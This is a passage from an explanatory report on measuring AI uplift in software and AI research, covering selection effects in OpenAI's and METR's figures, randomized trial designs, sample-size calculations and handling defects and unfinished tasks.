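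Task selection also affects benchmark results, because someone has to choose the benchmarks. Most of them have clear answers, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not apply to more complex real-world work.

### OpenAI's success rates on delegated tasks

OpenAI has measured how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. OpenAI published new figures in November 2026 in a second report titled *Research acceleration*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones:

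| Estimated time for a person | Completed without human help in March | Completed without human help in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents are a likely reason for the increase, but researchers also decide which tasks to delegate. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 80% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, and every task would take a person about three hours.

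| Situation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 95 | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Staff delegate more easy tasks | 43 | 57 | 80% | 20% | 46% |
| Staff then delegate more hard tasks | 20 | 80 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| The agent improves, with the same tasks as in the row above | 20 | 80 | 90% | 30% | 42% |

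In the second row, the rate doubles even though the agent hasn't improved. In the last row, the agent is better at both kinds of task, but the overall rate is below 46% because staff trust it with harder work.

Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person controls for only part of this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, shifting 10% of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

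The mix of tasks at OpenAI has changed. OpenAI said in its September report that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, and that monitoring had grown noticeably. The first change would tend to lower the success rate and the second to raise it, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Readers could hold the mix constant if they had success rates for each kind of task in both March and October.

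The rate also depends on who judges success. For the September report, an AI classifier judged each task, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier can judge only 50 of 100 tasks and finds that 23 succeeded. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. If researchers increasingly delegate work whose results are hard to check, the reported rate will exclude more of their tasks.

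### From an agent's ability to the pace of research

An agent's ability to work alone, the benefit people get from using it and the speed of research are three different quantities. METR tracks the first with the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The longest time horizons have grown from around an hour in March 2025 to many hours now.

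OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of tasks that take two to four hours. This doesn't contradict METR's figure, because the tasks are different, and neither figure measures uplift. METR chooses tasks with answers that can be checked, while OpenAI's researchers choose their own tasks, many of which probably depend on knowledge of the company's systems or on judgments about what is worth doing.

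To see how the three quantities can differ, suppose a researcher has 60 hours of work, including ten three-hour tasks that an agent could attempt. The agent attempts all ten and completes five. The researcher spends half an hour per task instructing the agent and checking the result, then does the five failed tasks by hand. The ten tasks now take 5 + 15 = 20 hours instead of 30, so the researcher is 1.5 times as fast at them. All the work together takes 50 hours instead of 60, an uplift in time of 1.2. Research moves about 1.1 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, if compute is unchanged.

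The gain can be larger if a failed attempt still saves the researcher time or needs only a little help. In the first part of 2026, a person intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. The interventions count against the agents' ability to work alone, but delegating these tasks may still save hours of work. The gain can also be smaller if checking takes longer or if the agent succeeds mostly on optional tasks.

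These measures still differ even when researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Its researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but the company's compute had grown too. OpenAI expects overall research to speed up less than such figures suggest, because the hardest work to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers there had seen "signs of life".

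## Study designs that allow for developers' choices

A company-wide trend has no control group. METR's late-2025 trial had one, but developers withheld some of the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Researchers could avoid both problems by choosing the tasks themselves from work developers already plan to do, recording how developers would handle each task, and then randomly assigning whether they can use AI for it.

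### A trial with three conditions

Such a trial could have four steps:

1. Before announcing the trial, researchers copy the team's *backlog*, its list of planned work, and draw tasks from it at random.
2. A manager rates the value of each task. The developer who will do it forecasts how long it would take with and without AI, and declares whether they would delegate it.
3. Chance assigns each task to one of three conditions: AI barred, AI required or free choice. "Required" means that the developer must have an agent attempt the whole task before correcting or rewriting its work.
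4. Researchers follow every task until someone merges the code or a deadline passes. They analyze each task under the condition that chance assigned, even if the developer broke the rules or gave up.

Suppose the backlog resembles the earlier ten-task example, in which four tasks in ten suit AI and the developer knows which ones. The trial would give these average times in minutes:

| Developer's declaration | Share of tasks | AI barred | AI required | Free choice |
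|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would delegate | 40% | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Would not delegate | 60% | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| All tasks | 100% | 84 | 61 | 52 |

AI saves 67% of the time on the tasks that the developer would delegate and adds 25% to the time on the others. When the developer chooses which tasks to delegate, the work takes 38% less time than it would without AI. METR's trials either barred AI or let developers decide whether to use it, so they could measure this 38% reduction but not how AI would have changed the time spent on tasks that developers preferred to do by hand.

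The table also shows what the developer's judgment is worth. Delegating a random 40% of tasks would take 0.4 × 61 + 0.6 × 84 = 74.8 minutes per task. Free choice takes 52, so choosing well saves 22.8 minutes. In general,

value of choosing = p × (1 − p) × (effect on other tasks − effect on delegated tasks),

where p is the share of tasks the developer would delegate. Here this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (15 + 80) = 22.8. The value is zero if AI has the same effect on both kinds of task, and negative if developers delegate the wrong ones.

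The free-choice condition tests whether developers do what they declared. If they do, its average should match the one predicted from the other cells (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52). An actual average of 58 would suggest that they don't, perhaps because they hand over only parts of a task or take it back when an agent gets stuck.

The trial would slow the team down. Compared with free choice, the average task takes 32 minutes longer when AI is banned and 9 minutes longer when it is required. If a third of the tasks are assigned to each condition, the team spends an average of about 14 extra minutes per task, or 26% more time than usual.

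### Drawing tasks from the backlog

A backlog can underrepresent the tasks that suit AI, because developers may already have used AI to clear them. Suppose half of all new tasks suit AI and stay in the backlog for two days, while the other half stay for eight. On any given day, a fifth of the backlog suits AI (2 / (2 + 8)). A trial that sampled from this backlog would understate the benefit of AI even if developers withheld no tasks. Sampling tasks as they arrive avoids this problem.

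Many backlogs also contain old requests that nobody will ever work on, so researchers should draw only from tasks that the team expects to start soon. If they want to estimate total hours saved, they should make long tasks more likely to be drawn, because a simple random sample could easily miss a 20-hour task that accounts for half of a developer's work.

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to reject a task, such as a colleague having already fixed the bug. They should have to reject it before the random assignment and give a reason, so that readers can see how much work was excluded and what kind.

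Even a complete task list leaves out work that developers take up only because they have AI, so the trial measures time uplift on that fixed list. To measure value uplift, researchers have to let developers change what they work on, which means randomizing a unit larger than a single task.

### Preference trials in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because patients who choose a treatment may differ from those who refuse it. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, credits Rücker (1989) with a two-stage trial. Researchers first randomly divide participants into two groups. They then let people in one group choose their treatment and randomly assign treatments in the other.

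With coding tasks, this design can give the same answers as the three-condition trial without asking developers to declare anything. In the example, researchers would see that developers with free choice delegate 40% of their tasks and take 40 minutes on each. They would also see that tasks with AI required average 61 minutes. That average covers both kinds of task, so

61 = 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × (time with AI on the other tasks),

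which gives 75 minutes for the other tasks. The same reasoning applied to the AI-barred tasks, 84 = 0.4 × (time by hand on delegated tasks) + 0.6 × 60, gives 120 minutes.

These answers are less precise than direct averages. The calculation divides by 0.4, so an error of 3 minutes in the 84 becomes an error of 7.5 minutes in the 120. Precision also depends on how many participants get to choose, which is the subject of *Optimal allocation of participants for the estimation of selection, preference and treatment* (2012). The R package *2-Stage Preference Trial Design and Analysis* calculates the sample sizes.

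The 2012 paper distinguishes two ways preferences can affect results. A *selection effect* arises because people who would choose different treatments have different outcomes. In coding, the tasks developers would delegate may be longer than the others. A *preference effect* arises because people do better or worse depending on whether they get the treatment they wanted. A developer who wanted to delegate a task may work on it slowly out of annoyance if they aren't allowed to use AI.

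This annoyance and a real advantage of AI both lengthen the time developers take by hand on tasks they wanted to delegate, so neither the two-stage trial nor the three-condition trial can separate the two effects. Screen recordings would help by showing whether a developer took long breaks or struggled with the code.

### Getting honest declarations

If declarations have no consequences, developers have little reason to think about them carefully. Kaji shows that researchers can fix this by making the option a person names even slightly more likely to be assigned. For example, developers could choose freely on a third of tasks, whatever they declared. On each remaining task, they could have a 60% chance of being assigned their declared option and a 40% chance of being assigned the other.

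AI would then be required more often on tasks that suit it, so researchers need to estimate its effect separately for each kind of declaration and average the results, weighted by each kind's share of tasks. In the example, the average effect of requiring AI instead of barring it is −23 minutes. Simply comparing all AI-required tasks with all AI-barred tasks would give −21 minutes.

Some developers will still refuse to do certain tasks by hand. Kaji's design lets people switch, but only to the option they declared. Suppose a study randomly bars AI on 100 tasks that developers wanted to delegate, and they use it for 20 of them anyway. If the 100 tasks average 104 minutes and similar tasks that required AI average 40 minutes, the effect is (40 − 104) / 0.8 = −80 minutes.

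This is the same instrumental-variable calculation as in the company trials, and it covers only the tasks that developers were willing to do by hand. AI might save more time on the 20 refused tasks. The trial can't measure that, but researchers would know how many such tasks there were and how long developers expected them to take.

Researchers can also learn how much developers want AI for a task by using *selective trials*, which Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg proposed in 2012. In these trials, as Kaji summarizes them, people choose from a menu of treatment probabilities at different prices. For example, a developer might choose between being paid $100 for the task with a 50% chance of being allowed AI, and being paid $80 with an 80% chance. A developer who gives up $20 for the extra 30 percentage points values AI on that task at at least about $67 (20 / 0.3).

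Among developers who make the same choice, chance still decides who gets AI, so researchers can estimate its effect separately for those who want it badly and those who hardly care. Developers also pay real money for their choice, whereas the survey by METR (2026) asked technical workers what payment they would hypothetically accept to go without AI. But the price a developer will pay reflects comfort as well as speed, so researchers still need to measure how long the work takes.

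Lowering the chance of being barred from using AI would make long tasks easier for developers to accept. If AI turns a 20-hour task into a 2-hour one, a 50% chance of having to work by hand adds an average of 9 hours, while a 10% chance adds only 1.8. With a 10% chance, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision, because so few would be done by hand. That may be worthwhile if developers would otherwise refuse long tasks.

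*Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) describes trials designed so that people prefer taking part to choosing the treatment that looks best to them beforehand. The method assumes that participants can't tell which treatment they received, an assumption that fails when the treatment is a coding agent. But the paper also notes that some medical treatments are available only in a trial. A coding trial could similarly attract heavy AI users by offering a model they can't get elsewhere.

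### Tasks, weeks, developers or teams

After its late-2025 trial, METR (2026) listed six ways to continue studying productivity. Three are experiments: shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay; trials with a fixed task; and trials that randomize developers. The other three are observational data, questionnaires and tests of what agents can do alone.

A short, well-paid trial is less of a burden on participants. Someone might agree to two days without AI but not to months of doing half their tasks without it. However, a two-day trial leaves out most long tasks and gives participants little time to learn the tool or change what they work on.

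The best unit to randomize depends on what researchers want to know.

| What chance assigns | What the trial measures | Main cost | Remaining sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Effect on a fixed list of tasks | Some tasks take longer | Refused tasks, overlapping work |
| Weeks | Effect of availability on a week's output | Whole weeks without AI | Postponed tasks, carry-over |
| Developers | Effect of availability over months, including new tasks | Many participants | People who decline, spillovers |
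| Teams | The same, including most effects on colleagues | Even more participants | Teams that decline, contact between teams |
| Order of rollout | Effect of getting a tool earlier | Some teams wait | Early use by waiting teams |
| AI model, on a fixed task | Gain from the better model | A day per participant | Unrepresentative task |

Randomizing weeks suits developers who run several agents at once, because nobody has to divide an hour between two tasks. However, developers may save up work for weeks when AI is allowed. Suppose a developer would finish ten tasks every week with or without AI, but postpones three from an AI-barred week to the next week, when AI is allowed. The counts become 7 and 13, and AI appears to raise output by 86%. Researchers can reduce this problem by announcing each week's condition only on Monday morning and by setting each week's tasks in advance, although a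 fixed list also prevents task substitution.

Carry-over is another problem with switching people back and forth. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found in its experiments that about ten minutes with AI made people do worse without it. Nobody knows how long this effect lasts for programmers. A trial could leave out data from the first day or two after each switch and check whether the estimate changes.

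The order of conditions should also be random. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment at the clothing company Gap on ways of working with AI, randomly assigned pairs of employees to two groups. But the whole control group worked in the morning and the whole treatment group in the afternoon, so any effect of the time of day is mixed with the effect of the treatment.

Randomizing developers, as the company trials of Copilot did, captures task substitution. But METR warns that this design has less statistical power and makes it harder to recruit people who don't want to work without AI, since they might lose it for the whole trial.

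Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) avoided the recruitment problem by enrolling social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. A randomly chosen 400 of them got Claude Code free for two months. Six months into the trial, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not posted or submitted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

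In the same study, researchers who had already chosen to adopt agents produced more research than those who had not. Comparing these two groups could overstate the agents' effect, because more productive people may adopt them earlier. The trial avoids this problem, but its result applies to late adopters, who may have less to gain.

A quarter of the control group also used AI for data cleaning, compared with 34% of the people given Claude Code. With a gap of only 9 percentage points, even a large effect of using AI for data cleaning would produce only a small difference between the group averages. Trials with developers would probably have the same problem in late 2026 unless they barred AI altogether.

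When one developer's extra code takes up a colleague's time, researchers should randomize whole teams. A company that plans to give everyone a new agent can randomize the order in which teams get it. This causes little disruption, because nobody loses a tool they already have, and it makes the parallel-trends assumption true on average. But early teams need to have the agent for months before late teams get it. At the electronics manufacturer that tested Copilot, this gap lasted only weeks, and the estimate was too noisy to be useful.

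An AI company could use the same method to measure how much a new model speeds up the company's research, by randomly choosing which research teams get the model first. It would have to fix each team's share of computing power beforehand. Otherwise, teams with the new model might run more experiments and leave less computing power for the others, which would exaggerate the model's estimated benefit.

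Outside events sometimes replace randomization. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and users lost access after the company received an export control directive. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the loss and later return of the model as a natural experiment. A busy month can lead developers to adopt a model, but it could not have caused this loss of access, because developers did not choose when it happened.

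On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, but the study concluded that higher-scoring models did not get more work done. Losing Fable 5 may also have changed speed and usage limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability. The study also examined ordinary model upgrades, but the comparison groups for three of them had only 17 to 27 developers.

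### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

Few developers would object to a trial in which everyone has AI. In METR's November 2026 pilot, for example, people used Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a script run faster. The pilot's 1.8-fold speedup is the ratio of the times taken to reach the same result, which were eight hours with Opus 4.6 and 4.4 hours with Fable 5.

That ratio depends on how quickly progress slows. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time by 48% after 4.4 hours and by 50% after eight, while people with Fable 5 reach 50% after 4.4 hours. The speedup is 1.8-fold, but the two groups' results at 4.4 hours differ by only two percentage points. Researchers should therefore publish the whole curve over time, not just the ratio at one point.

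Speeding up a script has a clear score, so agents can try many versions and keep the best. A better model's advantage may be larger or smaller on research tasks where it is hard to tell whether an idea worked.

Without a no-AI group, the pilot can't measure how much either model helps. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 makes them only 1.4 times as fast. An employer deciding whether to pay for AI at all would need to know which is true.

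Researchers could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results, but errors would accumulate. Three comparisons, each with a standard error of 0.2 in log time, give a combined standard error of 0.35. Even without errors, the combined result would measure progress only since the oldest model compared.

A no-AI group recruited today would not give a pre-AI baseline, because people who rely on AI may have become slower without it. The blog post *Cyborg evals* illustrates this with a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 hours now. To measure the gain over pre-AI work, researchers would need task times recorded before people came to rely on AI.

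### How many tasks a trial needs

The number of tasks depends on the size of the effect and on how much task times vary for other reasons. For a trial with two equally large groups, the usual formula is

tasks per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

Here d is the difference to detect, in log time, and s is the standard deviation of log time that remains after accounting for the forecasts. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

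If s is 0.8, about two thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as predicted from the forecast. The confidence intervals from METR's trials imply that s was roughly 0.6 in the first trial and 0.8 in the second, assuming randomization split the second trial's tasks about evenly. For a 10% increase in task time with AI, d is ln 1.1, or 0.095. With s at 0.8, detecting that increase requires 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.095², or about 1,100 tasks per group.

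| Change in task time | Tasks per group if s = 0.8 | Tasks per group if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | 1,100 | 620 |
| −10% | 900 | 510 |
| −20% | 200 | 110 |
| −50% | 21 | 12 |

If tasks take two hours on average, 2,200 of them would cost about $660,000 at the $150 an hour that METR first paid, or $220,000 at $50. Large effects take far fewer tasks to detect. If AI halves the time on tasks that developers would delegate, a few dozen of those would be enough. Estimating the value of choosing takes more tasks, because it depends on the difference between AI's effect on tasks developers would delegate and its effect on those they wouldn't. When half of the tasks fall into each category, detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many tasks as detecting an overall effect of that size.

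The formula treats tasks as independent, but tasks done by the same developer tend to be alike. If a study randomizes developers instead of tasks, researchers must multiply the number of tasks it gives by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of tasks per developer and r is the correlation between two tasks by the same developer. With 20 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 3,200 tasks from 160 developers.

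Having each developer do some tasks with AI and some without cancels out differences in general speed, but not differences in how much AI helps each person. If the true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log time, a trial with 100 people would need about 1,700 tasks per group to detect a 10% increase for developers in general. A trial with 30 people could not reach the required precision with any number of tasks.

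Effects may vary even more between settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzed METR's first trial on the assumption that AI's effect differs between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long, even if AI did not improve. The assumption may be too pessimistic for trials of similar teams, but the possibility of such wide variation is a reason to run several medium-sized trials at different companies instead of one very large one.

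### Value, defects and unfinished tasks

Managers should rate tasks before the random assignment, so that their opinion of AI can't affect the ratings. In a trial that randomizes tasks, researchers can then check whether AI saves time on the work that matters most. In a trial that randomizes developers or teams, they can add up the value of finished work. Managers from another team could rate work that developers took up during the trial afterwards, without knowing who had AI.

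Researchers should count defects per task and per unit of value rather than per line, because AI changes the number of lines of code. They should follow the code for at least six months and record each bug's severity and the hours spent fixing it. For security, they can run the same scanner before and after every change and have specialists check a random sample by hand, because some of the scanner's warnings are false alarms.

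Reviewers should not know which condition a task was in. Researchers would have to remove commit trailers and agent configuration files, but reviewers might still recognize AI's style. Researchers can test for this by asking reviewers to guess whether each task involved AI. If half of the tasks did, reviewers who guess correctly about 50% of the time are effectively blind. If they are right 80% of the time, their opinions of AI may have influenced their judgments. The time they spend reviewing should count towards the total time for the task.

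A trial report should give, for each condition, the number of tasks drawn, removed before assignment, assigned and finished, along with their forecast hours. Because researchers fix the list of tasks, they could pay a bonus for each finished task without tempting developers to split tasks, which was one of METR's worries in its first trial. Developers might still lower their standards to earn the bonus, so someone would have to approve the code before they were paid.

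Some tasks will still go unfinished, and the estimated effect of AI depends on how long they would have taken. Suppose developers finish all 100 tasks on which AI is allowed, in an average of 90 minutes, but only 80 of the 100 on which it is barred, in an average of 100 minutes. Comparing only finished tasks suggests that AI saves 10% of the time. If the other 20 would have taken 30 minutes each, the average without AI would be 86 minutes, and AI would have lengthened the work by 5%. If they would have taken eight hours each, the average would be 176 minutes, and AI would have saved 49%.

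Researchers should report this whole range, even though it is wide. Comparing medians often gives a narrower range. If developers abandoned the 20 tasks because the work was taking too long, researchers can count each one as longer than the median without knowing its exact time. This would be wrong for a short task that someone abandoned out of boredom, so developers should record how long they worked on each task and why they stopped.
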